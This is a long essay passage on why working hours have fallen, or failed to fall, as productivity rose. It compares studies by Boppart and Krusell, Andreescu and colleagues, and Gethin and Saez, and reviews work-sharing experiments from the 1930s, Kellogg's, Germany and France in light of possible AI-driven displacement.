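In a 2005 study, the economists Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote attributed most of the difference in working hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation (summarized in Dasdan 2026, *The Tragedy of Productivity*). They argued that unions in declining industries campaigned for shorter hours so that more people could keep their jobs, and that culture and taxes mattered less.

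The dates of several large cuts fit this account. Dermendzhiev (2026), in *Why Aren't We Working Less?*, lists a 1982 Dutch agreement that accepted smaller wage increases in return for shorter hours, a seven-week strike by German metalworkers in 1984 that led to a 35-hour week by 1995, and France's 35-hour law of 2000. American unions were much weaker, representing 20 per cent of workers in 1983 and 10 per cent in 2025. But German membership also fell, from 34 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent, so membership alone is a poor guide to bargaining power.

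Huberman and Minns think the difference began much earlier. They find that, allowing for income, Americans, Canadians and Australians have tended to work longer than Europeans since about 1900. They suggest that low population density shortened commutes, which made it cheaper to go to work. Gilmore's figures don't fit this pattern well for Australia, whose factory workers had a shorter working year than Britain's in both 1870 and 1910. Huberman and Minns also argue against using government policy to shorten hours in such sparsely populated countries, but Henning (2019) disputes this in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, using New Zealand's history.

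Political support for Europe's shorter hours may not last. Fortune (2025) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on Germans to work more and said that a four-day week would not maintain the country's prosperity.

#### Pay that lagged behind productivity

Friedman's simpler explanation for the United States is that most workers did not get the rise in income that would have let them work less. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of workers without supervisory duties rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but was $20.13 forty years later. The average workweek also stopped falling in the 1970s.

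Dermendzhiev reports that American output per hour outside farming has risen by 138 per cent since 1979, while average hourly compensation, including benefits, has risen by only 56 per cent. Estimates of the typical worker's gain are lower, at 13 to 30 per cent depending on the measure of pay. One study he cites, covering the years up to 2014, attributes six tenths of the gap between productivity and typical pay to faster pay growth for top earners, three tenths to prices rising faster for what workers buy than for what they produce, and only one tenth to a falling labour share.

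The size of the recent decline in hours fits Friedman's explanation. With an elasticity of −0.15, productivity growth of 138 per cent would cut hours by about 12 per cent. A pay rise of 13 to 30 per cent would cut them by only 2 to 4 per cent, which is close to the actual fall of 5 per cent since 1985.

Friedman's view that people needed higher pay before they would work less fits the earlier period much less well. Wages grew quickly between 1950 and 1970, but the average week of employed white men only fell from 43.4 hours to 43.1, according to figures Whaples reports. The overall average fell mainly because more women took jobs and their weeks became shorter. Slow pay growth may help explain why hours have not fallen since the 1970s, but it cannot be the main reason the 40-hour week became so firmly established before then.

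### Are Americans overworked?

Schor argues that employers kept workers from gaining more free time. The American standard week has been 40 hours since 1940, and she points out that productivity has risen about fourfold since then. In her account, employers offer more pay but seldom let workers choose more free time instead, because they prefer a few people working long hours to many working short ones. Health insurance costs an employer the same for a part-timer as for someone who works 50 hours, and salaried employees get no extra pay for extra hours.

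Workers then get used to spending what they earn. Schor calls many purchases positional, meaning that they benefit the buyer less once the neighbours have them too, as with the respectable goods that de Vries described. Everyone therefore keeps earning to keep up. Such purchases meet what Keynes called relative needs, which he thought would matter less as people grew richer.

The cereal maker Kellogg's, whose history Whaples recounts, gave its workers the choice that Schor says is missing. The company adopted a six-hour day in the Depression and returned to eight hours during the Second World War. In 1946, 87 per cent of its women and 71 per cent of its men voted to go back to six hours. Over the next decade most departments switched to eight, and the last six-hour department did so in 1985. Workers told the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt that they needed money for consumer goods and wanted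 to keep up with their neighbours. Some men also said they got in their wives' way at home.

Both sides can use this case. The workers chose money over free time they could have kept, which suggests that employers are not the only obstacle to shorter hours. But their reasons were the ones Schor gives, and management also pushed for longer shifts as the cost of benefits rose.

Schor's claim that American hours crept up from the 1980s into the 2010s is weaker than her explanation of why they stayed long. In the JILPT table, hours per worker fell from 1,882 in 1985 to 1,880 in 2000 and 1,810 in 2010. Whaples writes that few economists accept her earlier figures either, because she relied on opinion surveys and did not explain how she corrected other sources.

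Time diaries, in which people record what they do throughout the day, also count housework. Whaples reports these averages for American adults, with and without jobs, from a study by the economists Juster and Stafford:

| Hours per week | Men, 1965 | Men, 1981 | Women, 1965 | Women, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 51.6 | 44.0 | 18.9 | 23.9 |
| Housework | 11.5 | 13.8 | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| Total | 63.1 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.4 |

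Women did five more hours of paid work a week but eleven fewer hours of housework. Both sexes had more free time in 1981, although Schor thinks Americans were losing free time during this period.

Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, added up paid work, housework and schooling for the whole US population and found that leisure per head rose by only four or five hours a week in a hundred years. Like Gethin and Saez, they found almost no change in paid hours among people of prime working age. Young people did much less paid work, but they spent most of the freed time in school.

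Ramey and Francis's result depends on how they classify activities. In a 2006 version of the same study, they found that leisure per head was about the same as in 1900, and that extra schooling offset 70 per cent of the fall in working hours. Fogel's lifetime figures, which CORE Econ reproduces, show a very large rise in leisure since 1880. Part of the disagreement is over whether a teenager who studies instead of working on a farm has gained free time. The results also depend on whether the calculation covers male household heads, as one of Fogel's did, or the whole population.

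Schor's description of people short of time is more convincing for families than for individual workers. Bell and Slaughter find that the average British couple now does 15 per cent more paid work than it did four decades ago, even though hours per worker are lower. Two parents who each work 35 hours a week together work 25 hours more than a father who worked 45, and neither is at home during the day.

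## How much of the productivity gain became free time

The estimates of Boppart and colleagues imply that people take about a fifth of productivity growth as free time. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 35 to 40 per cent since 1800. Gethin and Saez find that people aged 20 to 59 work about as much in rich countries as in poor ones, which suggests a share close to zero. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different groups of people and define the share differently. Economists disagree more about why hours fell.

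### A slow fall and the preferences behind it

Boppart and colleagues start from yearly hours per head in 25 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, between 1870 and 1998. Hours fell by an average of 0.46 per cent a year. The decline is too slow to notice from one year to the next, but even a rate of 0.4 per cent a year halves hours in about 175 years.

The fall was less steady in individual countries. According to the VoxEU column, it was about 1 per cent a year in France and Germany after the Second World War and close to zero in the United States. The data set's earliest figures are weak because they are extrapolated for every country except Britain.

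Boppart and Krusell estimate ν, the hours elasticity with its sign reversed, at about 0.2 from the ratio of the fall in hours to productivity growth. This ratio is weak evidence that productivity caused the fall, because it can be calculated for any two steady trends, whether or not one caused the other. Better evidence is that across 21 countries between 1955 and 2010, hours tended to fall more where productivity grew faster, although South Korea was an exception.

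They then ask what people must want for hours to keep falling at the same rate however rich they become. When productivity doubles, an extra hour of work buys twice as many goods. People will still choose to work less if the value they place on one more good falls by more than half. Boppart and Krusell prove that a constant rate of decline requires well-being to depend on hours through this product:

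hours × consumption^(ν/(1−ν))

With ν at 0.2, the exponent on consumption is a quarter. Hours worked multiplied by the fourth root of consumption acts as a measure of the burden of work, so the same hours are a greater burden when people consume more. In the long run, people keep this burden constant. If consumption rises sixteenfold, its fourth root doubles, so hours must halve. Productivity has then risen 32-fold, because people produce 16 times as much in half the time.

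The proof shows that unchanging preferences can produce a steady fall in hours. Boppart and Krusell chose the parameter ν to match that fall, so the proof can't show that people have such preferences.

### What "35 to 40 per cent" means

Andreescu and colleagues cover the whole world from 1800 to 2025, using surveys of households and workers from 1960 onward and mostly factory surveys before that. They estimate that hours per worker fell from about 3,200 a year to 2,100, while output per hour rose from €0.70 to €16 in 2025 prices.

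The average worker therefore has 1,100 more hours a year away from work. Their share of the total gain depends on what each hour is worth:

| Value of a freed hour | Extra output per worker | Value of freed hours | Free time's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16 (productivity in 2025) | €31,360 | €17,600 | 36% |
| €0.70 (productivity in 1800) | €31,360 | €770 | 2% |

Both prices are extreme. A fairer method values each freed hour at the productivity of its own time. It treats the 225 years as many small gains and finds the share of each gain that people took as free time. If that share was constant, it equals a ratio of logarithms:

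log(3,200 ÷ 2,100) ÷ log(16 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.13

By this measure, people took about 13 per cent of productivity growth as free time. This is also the elasticity of hours with respect to productivity, with the sign reversed, so it is the number to compare with Boppart and Krusell's figure of one fifth.

Andreescu and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which the share of the productivity gain that went to leisure is the percentage fall in hours. They estimate an elasticity of about −0.15 and calculate that a 24-fold rise in productivity leaves hours at 24^(−0.15), or 62 per cent, of their old level, so they put leisure's share at 38 per cent. Their projections use the same definition. In one scenario for 2100, hours per head fall by about 45 per cent, and they report that 45 per cent of the gain becomes leisure.

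When productivity rises 24-fold, the percentage fall in hours is close to the share of the gain taken as free time, valued at today's productivity. It is a badly misleading guide to that share when the rise is smaller. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of someone who works 40 hours a week. A forecaster who cuts hours by 38 per cent will predict a 25-hour week, while one who assumes that 38 per cent of the extra output becomes free time will predict about 32 hours. The actual estimate by Andreescu and colleagues, an elasticity of −0.15, implies 36 hours.

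#### The long average hides three periods

Hours per head did not fall throughout the two centuries. Andreescu and colleagues divide the change this way:

| Period | Change in hours per head, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1800–1860 | +4% |
| 1860–1980 | −41% |
| 1980–2025 | +8% |

Working hours fell by 0.44 per cent a year between 1860 and 1980, almost the same as Boppart and Krusell's rate for 25 countries. Productivity rose roughly six- or sevenfold over the same period, which implies an elasticity of hours with respect to productivity of nearly −0.3. Andreescu and colleagues find an elasticity of hours per worker of just −0.08 when they follow each country over time since 1980.

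The starting figure of 3,200 hours is doubtful because the early data on hours come mainly from factories, while agriculture employed 68 per cent of the world's workers in 1800. Andreescu and colleagues reply that since 1960 the factory week has usually been only an hour or two longer than the week in other work, but that comparison groups farms with shops and offices. The NBER digest of Gethin and Saez's research reports that farm workers work about 40 hours a week at every level of development, while people in manufacturing and market services in middle-income countries work about 50.

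If farm workers in 1800 also averaged 40 hours a week, or 2,080 a year, the average for all workers was about 2,400 hours. Hours per worker would then have fallen by only 14 per cent, and the logarithmic share of the productivity gain that became free time would be about 5 per cent. Farm workers may well have worked longer than that, but the true share is probably still below 13 per cent.

### How far away a fifteen-hour week is

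Small differences between elasticities matter a great deal for large productivity gains. These are the results for someone who now works 40 hours a week:

| Hours elasticity | Week after productivity doubles | Week after a tenfold rise | Rise needed for a 15-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (since 1980) | 37.8 hours | 33.3 hours | more than 100,000-fold |
| −0.15 (since 1800) | 36.1 hours | 28.3 hours | about 690-fold |
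| −0.20 (Boppart and Krusell) | 34.8 hours | 25.2 hours | about 135-fold |
| −0.30 (roughly 1860–1980) | 32.5 hours | 20.0 hours | about 26-fold |

If the elasticity of working hours with respect to productivity is −0.2, a tenfold rise in productivity shortens a 40-hour week to about 25 hours. Reaching Keynes's 15-hour week would require a 135-fold rise, which would take about 250 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or about 50 years at 10 per cent. World productivity has risen only 24-fold since 1800.

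The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over such a wide range. Andreescu and colleagues suggest that an extra free hour was probably worth more to someone who worked 60 hours a week without holidays than it is to someone with a 40-hour week and several weeks of leave. If so, the elasticity will shrink further as hours fall.

### Men's hours fell while women's rose

Gethin and Saez combined labour surveys from 160 countries, home to 97 per cent of the world's population. Their data span more than 20 years for 86 of those countries, but most of their evidence compares rich and poor countries today. *Global Working Hours*, the paper behind their article, reports that in many countries a fall in men's hours has exactly offset a rise in women's. Employed men work shorter weeks than they used to, and more women have jobs.

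The time-use surveys that Andreescu and colleagues collected show the same exchange over half a century. Paid work here includes unpaid work on a family farm or in a family business, and home work includes childcare:

| Hours per week, ages 15–64 | Women, paid | Women, home | Men, paid | Men, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1960–80 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 12.9 |
| Europe, 2000–25 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 16.5 |
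| North America and Oceania, 1960–80 | 16.5 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 14.2 |
| North America and Oceania, 2000–25 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 16.9 |

Assuming equal numbers of men and women, average paid hours per adult went from 23.7 to 23.5 a week in Europe and from 26.0 to 26.2 in North America and Oceania. Hours barely changed even though productivity roughly doubled or more in both regions.

Paid hours will not necessarily stay constant. Women's hours rose partly because many women had been shut out of paid work, and that source of extra hours runs out once as many women as men have jobs. Boppart and colleagues make this point about the United States. Women already do 42 per cent of paid hours in Europe and 44 per cent in North America and Oceania. If men's hours keep falling, women's will offset less of the decline in future.

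Theories of individual choice don't easily explain why more women took paid jobs. Boppart and colleagues include the narrowing pay gap between men and women in a model of American hours since 1960, but the pay gap alone doesn't account for the change. They also have to assume that holding a job was about 5.5 times as unpleasant or difficult for a woman in the 1960s as in 2008. They have no direct measure of this difficulty, but discrimination and a lack of daycare may both have contributed to it.

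The finding that American hours have been stable over the long run also depends on how well old censuses recorded women's work. Women's employment was high in the farming societies of the early nineteenth century, fell until the middle of the twentieth, and then recovered. Andreescu and colleagues warn that the historical censuses asked about unpaid farm work in different ways and are hard to compare with modern surveys. If the 1900 census missed some of this work, Americans of prime working age worked more than 30 hours a week then, and their hours have fallen since.

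### Free time from less housework

None of the headline estimates includes work at home, although much of the recent gain in free time came from doing less of it. The average European adult's total for the two kinds of work in the table fell from 53.1 hours a week to 47.3. In North America and Oceania, the total fell from 52.5 hours to about 49. Almost all of the decline was in housework and care, with women doing 10 to 15 fewer hours a week and men about three more.

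The decimals overstate the precision of these changes, because few European countries ran time-use surveys in the 1960s and 1970s. The early average relies mainly on France and Germany. But the fall in European women's home work is so large that it would probably appear with a different mix of countries too.

Women still work longer than men when paid and unpaid work are added together, by about seven hours a week in Europe. Andreescu and colleagues find that European women earn 12 per cent less than men per hour of paid work, and 45 per cent less when the same earnings are divided by all hours of work.

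Unpaid work matters even more for comparisons with 1800. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of the work that counts towards national output was unpaid then. Most of it was family labour on farms, and about 6 per cent was slavery and other forced labour. The unpaid share is now 9 per cent. If housework is included, it fell only from 58 per cent to 49. The 58 per cent figure is an informed guess, projected backward from recent patterns because no comparable time-use survey existed before 1960.

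A forecast of paid hours would miss any free time that people gain from machines that cook, clean or look after relatives, because it doesn't count unpaid work at home.

### How the three results fit together

| Study | Whose hours | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppart and colleagues | Whole population | 25 countries, 1870–1998 | −0.46% a year |
| Andreescu and colleagues | People with jobs | World, 1800–2025 | −34% in total |
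| Gethin and Saez | Everyone aged 20–59 | Mostly rich and poor countries today | Little change |

The last two rows are consistent because hours per worker can fall while hours per adult stay level, as happened in the United States after 1900.

Age explains most of the remaining difference in the United States. Boppart and Krusell use Ramey and Francis's series for everyone aged 14 and over, in which weekly hours fell by 0.29 per cent a year between 1900 and 2005, or about a quarter in all. Hours barely changed among people of prime working age, so nearly all of this fall came from teenagers staying at school and older people retiring.

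NBER reports that people aged 15 to 19 worldwide now work an average of 7.4 hours a week, and people over 60 work 11. Each rise of one percentage point in school attendance is associated with a fall of about a quarter of an hour in young people's weekly work, so a rise from 40 to 90 per cent would correspond to about 12 fewer hours a week.

Schooling and pensions can't account for the whole fall in hours. In France and Germany, hours per person aged 15 to 64 fell by about 1 per cent a year after 1950, or almost half in total. People aged 20 to 59 do most of the work in that age range, so their hours must have fallen too. Gethin and Saez accept that hours decline in many countries at later stages of development. Their finding of stability is an average across countries at many levels of income, and it describes post-war Europe poorly.

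### Did people choose shorter hours?

The studies disagree about what caused the decline in working hours. Boppart and Krusell think that people wanted more free time as they grew richer. They leave laws and unions out of their theory because they think institutions must respond to people's preferences over a long enough period. They argue that a similar decline in so many countries calls for a common cause.

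Andreescu and colleagues call the relationship between productivity and hours a "political" elasticity. They argue that employers want long hours and that workers could shorten them only by organizing. A law or union agreement also cuts everyone's hours together, so nobody falls behind their neighbours by working less.

The timing supports the view that unions and labour parties helped shorten working hours. Most of the decline came between 1860 and 1980, when they were growing or strong. Hours rose before 1860, and the elasticity shrank after 1980. But the elasticity could also have shrunk because people already had enough free time, so the timing alone can't show whether unions and labour parties caused the decline.

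Differences in working hours between equally productive countries are harder for the choice theory to explain. Output per hour is about €55 to €60 in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, but output per head is 20 to 30 per cent higher in the United States than in the leading European countries, entirely because Americans work more. If productivity determined hours, people in these countries would work about the same amount.

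Andreescu and colleagues note that self-employed people's hours have moved in the same direction as employees' hours, and see this as a sign that social norms matter. But self-employed people have no boss to bargain with, and limits on employees' hours don't usually apply to them, so a desire for free time explains their shorter hours at least as easily.

Data on individuals are also inconclusive. Boppart and Krusell cite a 2014 study by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, which found that Americans with higher wages worked slightly fewer hours after adjusting for age and year. Its estimates imply a ν of 0.18, close to the historical figure. But many economists believe highly skilled people work longer hours, and Boppart and Krusell concede this would challenge their theory.

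#### Taxes or regulation

One version of the choice theory attributes the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States to taxes. A high tax on wages reduces the reward for an extra hour, so people work less. Boppart and Krusell think this is plausible, and note that American hours stopped falling around the time of President Reagan's tax cuts in the 1980s. Andreescu and colleagues object that European hours had already fallen substantially before governments introduced modern levels of taxation.

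Gethin and Saez's *Global Working Hours* tests the tax explanation across countries and finds that people of prime working age work much less where taxes on labour are high. The relationship weakens only partly after controlling for government transfers, which make it easier to live without a job. It disappears after also controlling for rules on working hours and the size of the formal sector, meaning jobs with legal contracts and protections. High-tax countries tend to have strict rules and many formal jobs, so regulation may explain the shorter hours that had been attributed to taxes.

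The NBER digest gives the size of these associations. Hours are about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest workplace rules, such as France, than in countries with none. Extra social spending worth 1 per cent of national income goes with 2 to 3 per cent fewer hours. Hours are almost 50 per cent lower in a country where every job is formal than in one where none is. That difference is too large to be the effect of contracts alone. Countries with mostly formal jobs also have more schools, more cities and higher incomes, and each of these could affect hours.

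The same problem weakens Gethin and Saez's claim that income has no effect on the hours of young and old people after controlling for schooling and pensions. If people in a country grow richer, they may want to retire earlier and vote for public pensions. In a comparison that holds pensions constant, the whole fall in hours will then be attributed to pensions, even though higher income led people to vote for them. This is Boppart and Krusell's point about institutions, and it is hard to answer with a statistical comparison between countries.

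*Why Are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models how people decide whether and how much to work, fits the model to data on taxes, transfers and hours, and finds that the income effect is the main reason hours are lower in richer countries. But people in such a model work less because they prefer to, so the model can't easily distinguish a preference for free time from a legal limit on the working week.

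Higher income probably makes people want more free time, whether they get it by changing jobs, joining a union or voting. But working weeks differ widely between equally productive countries, because they also depend on what employers offer and governments require. A forecast of working hours therefore depends on which historical period it uses. If productivity doubled, the pattern of 1860 to 1980 would shorten a 40-hour week to about 32 hours, while the pattern since 1980 would shorten it to about 38.

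## Shorter weeks or fewer workers, from the 1930s to now

An hours elasticity gives the size of a fall in working hours but not who works less. In *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week for everyone amount to the same number of working hours. He thinks whether the outcome is catastrophic or wonderful depends mostly on how a country distributes the remaining work. He also thinks governments have more control over that distribution than over AI's effect on work, and suggests an "AI dividend" of extra holidays. He notes that the fall in American hours since 1870 did not raise unemployment.

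Shorter weeks and fewer workers can cut total hours by the same amount, but their other effects differ. A worker who goes from five days to three needs a two-thirds rise in hourly pay to keep the same weekly income. Hourly pay has risen by far more than that since 1870, but the rise took a century and a half.

Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, makes a similar argument with American numbers. About 150 million workers average 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If AI raised productivity by a third, as Baker supposes, the same output would take 1,350 hours per worker, about what Germans work now. Baker mistakenly calculates 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker, which would require productivity to rise by half.

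Baker's calculation also assumes that output stays fixed, so people take the whole productivity gain as free time. With the long-run elasticity of −0.15, a productivity rise of a third would cut the average working year only to about 1,725 hours. If people also want more goods, a country has a much smaller reduction in hours to share out.

### How American factories have cut labour

Neumann, Taylor and Fishback (2013), in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked Over the Past 90 Years*, measured how American manufacturers split changes in total hours between the length of the week and the number of workers. For each three-month period, they calculated:

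share from the working week = change in log weekly hours ÷ change in log total hours

A share of 50 per cent means that shorter weeks and job cuts contributed equally. The table gives the median for each decade:

| Decade | Share when total hours fell | Share when total hours rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 38% | 32% |
| 1930s | 51% | 45% |
| 1950s | 33% | 26% |
| 1960s | 43% | 23% |
| 1970s | 31% | 23% |
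| 1980s | 27% | 38% |
| 1990s | 20% | 46% |
| 2000–11 | 15% | 64% |

By the 2000s, manufacturers typically made 85 per cent of any reduction in labour by cutting jobs. When they needed more labour again, they mostly lengthened the working week instead of hiring. A factory that repeats this over several recessions ends up with fewer workers, each working the same weekly hours as before.

These figures describe ordinary ups and downs in manufacturing, not displacement by technology. But they are a reason not to assume that American employers will respond to AI by shortening the working week without pressure to do so.

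### Work sharing in the Great Depression

The 1930s stand out because two presidents promoted work sharing, cutting everyone's hours so that fewer people lose their jobs. In November 1929, less than a month after the stock market crash, Herbert Hoover asked leading industrialists to shorten the week instead of laying people off. A year later US Steel was running at 38 per cent of capacity but still had as many employees as before, because it had cut the average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4.

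The manufacturing week fell from 44.5 hours in June 1930 to 32.8 in June 1932, and the number of workers fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million. At 44.5 hours a week, the work available in 1932 would have employed about 3.75 million people. Shorter weeks therefore kept roughly 1.35 million people in jobs, although some of the shortening would have happened without Hoover, as it had in earlier recessions.

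In April 1933 the Senate passed Senator Hugo Black's bill for a 30-hour week. Many in Franklin Roosevelt's administration thought the bill was too extreme. Roosevelt instead asked employers to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement, which limited the week to 35 hours and set a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour. Firms that signed could display a Blue Eagle, and 1.5 million volunteers went door to door asking people to shop at those firms. The average manufacturing week fell from 42.9 hours in July to 33.8 in November.

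*Work-sharing During the Great Depression* (Taylor, 2011) estimates that the shorter week created almost 2.5 million jobs in about four months. But the agreement also made firms raise hourly wages, which cancelled nearly half of the gain. Most of the rest disappeared once industries adopted codes that let them behave like cartels.

Price Fishback, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth studied the same programme using monthly records from individual factories. They compared the number of jobs that disappeared above the new limit on hours with the number that appeared just below it. According to the American Economic Association's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), their study found that employment was about 24 per cent higher in August 1933 than in July. The gain lasted through October and then faded. The 24 per cent figure is an upper limit because the comparison leaves out firms that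 already had short weeks, which may have lost workers.

Workers bore much of the cost of shorter weeks through lower incomes. Hourly pay grew 9.4 per cent faster in industries that had to shorten their weeks, but not by enough to make up for the lost hours. Firms began ignoring the 35-hour limit within months, though many never went back to the 50- or 60-hour weeks they had run before.

#### Kellogg's six-hour day

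Kellogg's divided its work among more people, although the amount of work had not fallen. In December 1930, its cereal plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, replaced three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour ones. The machines ran for as long as before, but the plant needed a fourth crew. *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (Best, 1933), a US Department of Labor report on the women at the plant, does not name the company. It reports that the number of women on the payroll rose from 298 to 415.

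The company raised women's hourly rates by 12.5 per cent at once and by the same amount a year later, so six hours eventually paid as much as seven and a half had. Still, 77 per cent of the women whose pay Best could compare earned less than before, mostly by less than a fifth. Of those who had worked both schedules, 77 per cent preferred the shorter one. Managers liked it too, since the company no longer needed meal breaks or a large cafeteria, and daily production rose.

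Management withdrew its support after 1938, partly because of the rising cost of benefits for each employee, according to Hunnicutt's article for the Context Institute. Workers in the last six-hour departments voted for eight-hour shifts in December 1984, after the company threatened to move most of the plant's jobs elsewhere. Hunnicutt argues in *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day* (1992) that the loss of employers' support also helped to end the wider American movement for shorter hours.

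### Why firms cut jobs before hours

Costs like these can make layoffs cheaper even when workers accept a full pay cut for a shorter week. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week. Each costs $30 an hour, plus $200 a week for health insurance and other expenses that don't depend on hours. New software then reduces the work it needs from 4,000 hours a week to 3,000:

| Choice | Wages | Fixed costs | Total per week |
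|---|---|---|---|
| 75 workers at 40 hours | $90,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
| 100 workers at 30 hours | $90,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |

Layoffs save the firm $5,000 a week. If each dismissal costs $10,000 in severance pay and later rehiring, 25 dismissals cost $250,000, and the firm needs 50 weeks to recover the money. An employer who expects a slump to end within a few months would therefore shorten the week. One who expects software to do the work permanently would dismiss people, with no rehiring to pay for. This is a reason to expect employers to shorten the week instead of dismissing people less often in response to AI than in a recession.

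Ben Bernanke and James Powell suggested two other reasons why American firms relied more on layoffs after the Second World War. Unemployment insurance paid people who had lost their jobs but not those on a short week, and unions often preferred layoffs of junior members. Neumann and colleagues think these reasons are only part of the explanation. In the 1920s unions were weak and there was no unemployment insurance, yet shorter weeks contributed about as much as they did between 1950 and 1980.

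Some work is also hard to divide. Two lawyers who share a case both have to read the file, so 20 hours from each may achieve less than 40 hours from one. *Firm Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (2024) explains that when workers and hours are imperfect substitutes, the length of the week itself affects output.

The difficulty is greatest when displacement is concentrated in particular occupations. Suppose a hospital employs 80 nurses and 20 billing clerks, and AI takes over all the billing. The hospital now needs a fifth less labour, but everyone could move to a four-day week only if the clerks did a fifth of the nursing. Tabarrok's two outcomes are real alternatives only if people can do each other's work or AI saves a similar share of time in most jobs. He expects AI to make many kinds of worker more productive, which would make sharing the work easier.

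### Short-time work in Germany

Germany subsidizes shorter weeks. Under its short-time work scheme, an employer cuts hours and pays only for the time worked, and the state employment agency replaces 60 per cent of the lost net pay, or 67 per cent for parents. Employers qualify only if the loss of work is temporary (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, *Short-Time Work Extensions*, 2025). A worker without children who takes home €2,000 a month and goes down to half-time would get about €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the agency.

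The number of people on the scheme peaked at just under 1.5 million in May 2009, according to the ifo Institute's *7.3 Million Employees on Short-Time Work in May* (2020). It reached almost 6 million in April 2020, more than a fifth of workers covered by social insurance, according to Eichhorst and Rinne's *IZA COVID-19 Crisis Response Monitoring* (2020).

Germany's output fell by about 7 per cent in the financial crisis without large job losses, but short-time work was only one reason. In VoxEU's *Short-time work*, Balleer and colleagues use a labour-market model to estimate that it saved 466,000 jobs, all of which they credit to the scheme's permanent rules. When the government eased access during recessions, it mainly helped firms that would have kept their workers anyway. The scheme also works better where dismissals are expensive. The model suggests it reduces swings in employment by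 21 per cent in Germany, but would reduce them by only 6.5 per cent if dismissals cost nothing.

Researchers at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2021), a foundation linked to Germany's unions, estimated that almost 2.2 million jobs were secured during the pandemic, compared with 330,000 in the financial crisis. These figures are arithmetic equivalents, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar firms that had no subsidy.

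In December 2012 the government unexpectedly doubled the maximum duration of short-time work support from six months to twelve. Brinkmann and colleagues compare firms that had started short-time work after June 2012, which got the longer support, with firms that had started just before, which did not. A year later, workers in the two groups were about equally likely to be out of work. Firms with shorter support had held down wage growth instead of dismissing people. Longer support seems mainly to have delayed workers' moves to other employers.

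The result concerns the length of support, so it doesn't show that the whole scheme was useless. But it weakens the case for using short-time work against AI displacement. If the work isn't coming back, a long subsidy may keep people in jobs they would be better off leaving.

### France's 35-hour week

France tried to create jobs by permanently reducing the standard week from 39 hours to 35 without a cut in pay, starting in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Keeping weekly pay the same raised the cost of an hour's work by 11.4 per cent, so the government also reduced payroll taxes on low wages.

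Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18, before and after the larger ones had to comply. They then use differences in how many full-time and low-paid workers each firm had to separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts:

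| Effect on firms by 2001 | Shorter week with tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | No change | −4% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |

A firm that moved everyone from 39 hours to 35 would have needed 11.4 per cent more workers to keep its total hours the same. On average, the firms hired no extra workers. They employed more managers and professionals but fewer people in lower-skilled jobs. The tax cuts prevented an overall loss of jobs, at a cost of about 63 per cent of a year's gross pay for each job saved.

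Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, had also compared large and small firms. They found no effect on total employment but more turnover, because firms replaced workers who had become more expensive. The law gave many people more free time but failed to share work with the unemployed.

### Is there a fixed amount of work to share?

Many economists expected this. They regard work sharing as a case of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to divide. If a law shortens the week but protects weekly pay, each hour costs more, and firms may respond by producing less or buying machines.

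Other European reforms had similar results. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) examines five national reforms between 1995 and 2007, comparing industries where many workers had been above the new limit with industries where few had. Hours fell and hourly wages rose in the more affected industries, but employment did not increase. *Working less for more* (Hanbury et al., 2023), a broader review, finds small positive effects on employment. Both findings imply far fewer new jobs than if firms had divided the same total hours among more workers.

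The lump-of-labour assumption is closer to true in a deep slump. In 1933 firms had too few customers to sell much more, however cheaply they produced, so dividing the available work created jobs for a while. Workers' incomes also fell with their hours, unlike in France.

The objection also applies to pessimistic forecasts about AI. Anyone who predicts that a 10 per cent saving in labour will destroy 10 per cent of jobs assumes that the amount of work is fixed. Baker makes the same assumption to show that, even then, jobs need not be lost. If cheaper production leads people to buy more, firms will need more labour than either calculation implies.

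The French law is also not a close test of shortening the week as productivity rises, because French firms had to absorb an 11.4 per cent increase in hourly cost while the reform raised their output per hour by only about 5 per cent. If AI raised output per hour by 11.4 per cent, a firm could pay the old weekly wage for 35 hours and produce as much as before at the same labour cost. A shorter week would then put much less pressure on jobs. But the firm could earn more by keeping people at work for 39 hours and selling the extra output.

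### Will employers offer a four-day week?

In *Four Days a Week* (2025), Schor argues that employers should respond to displacement by shortening everyone's hours instead of eliminating jobs. She expects AI to displace many workers and is less confident than most economists once were that new occupations will absorb them. As evidence that shorter hours are practical, she cites the trials of a four-day week at full pay.

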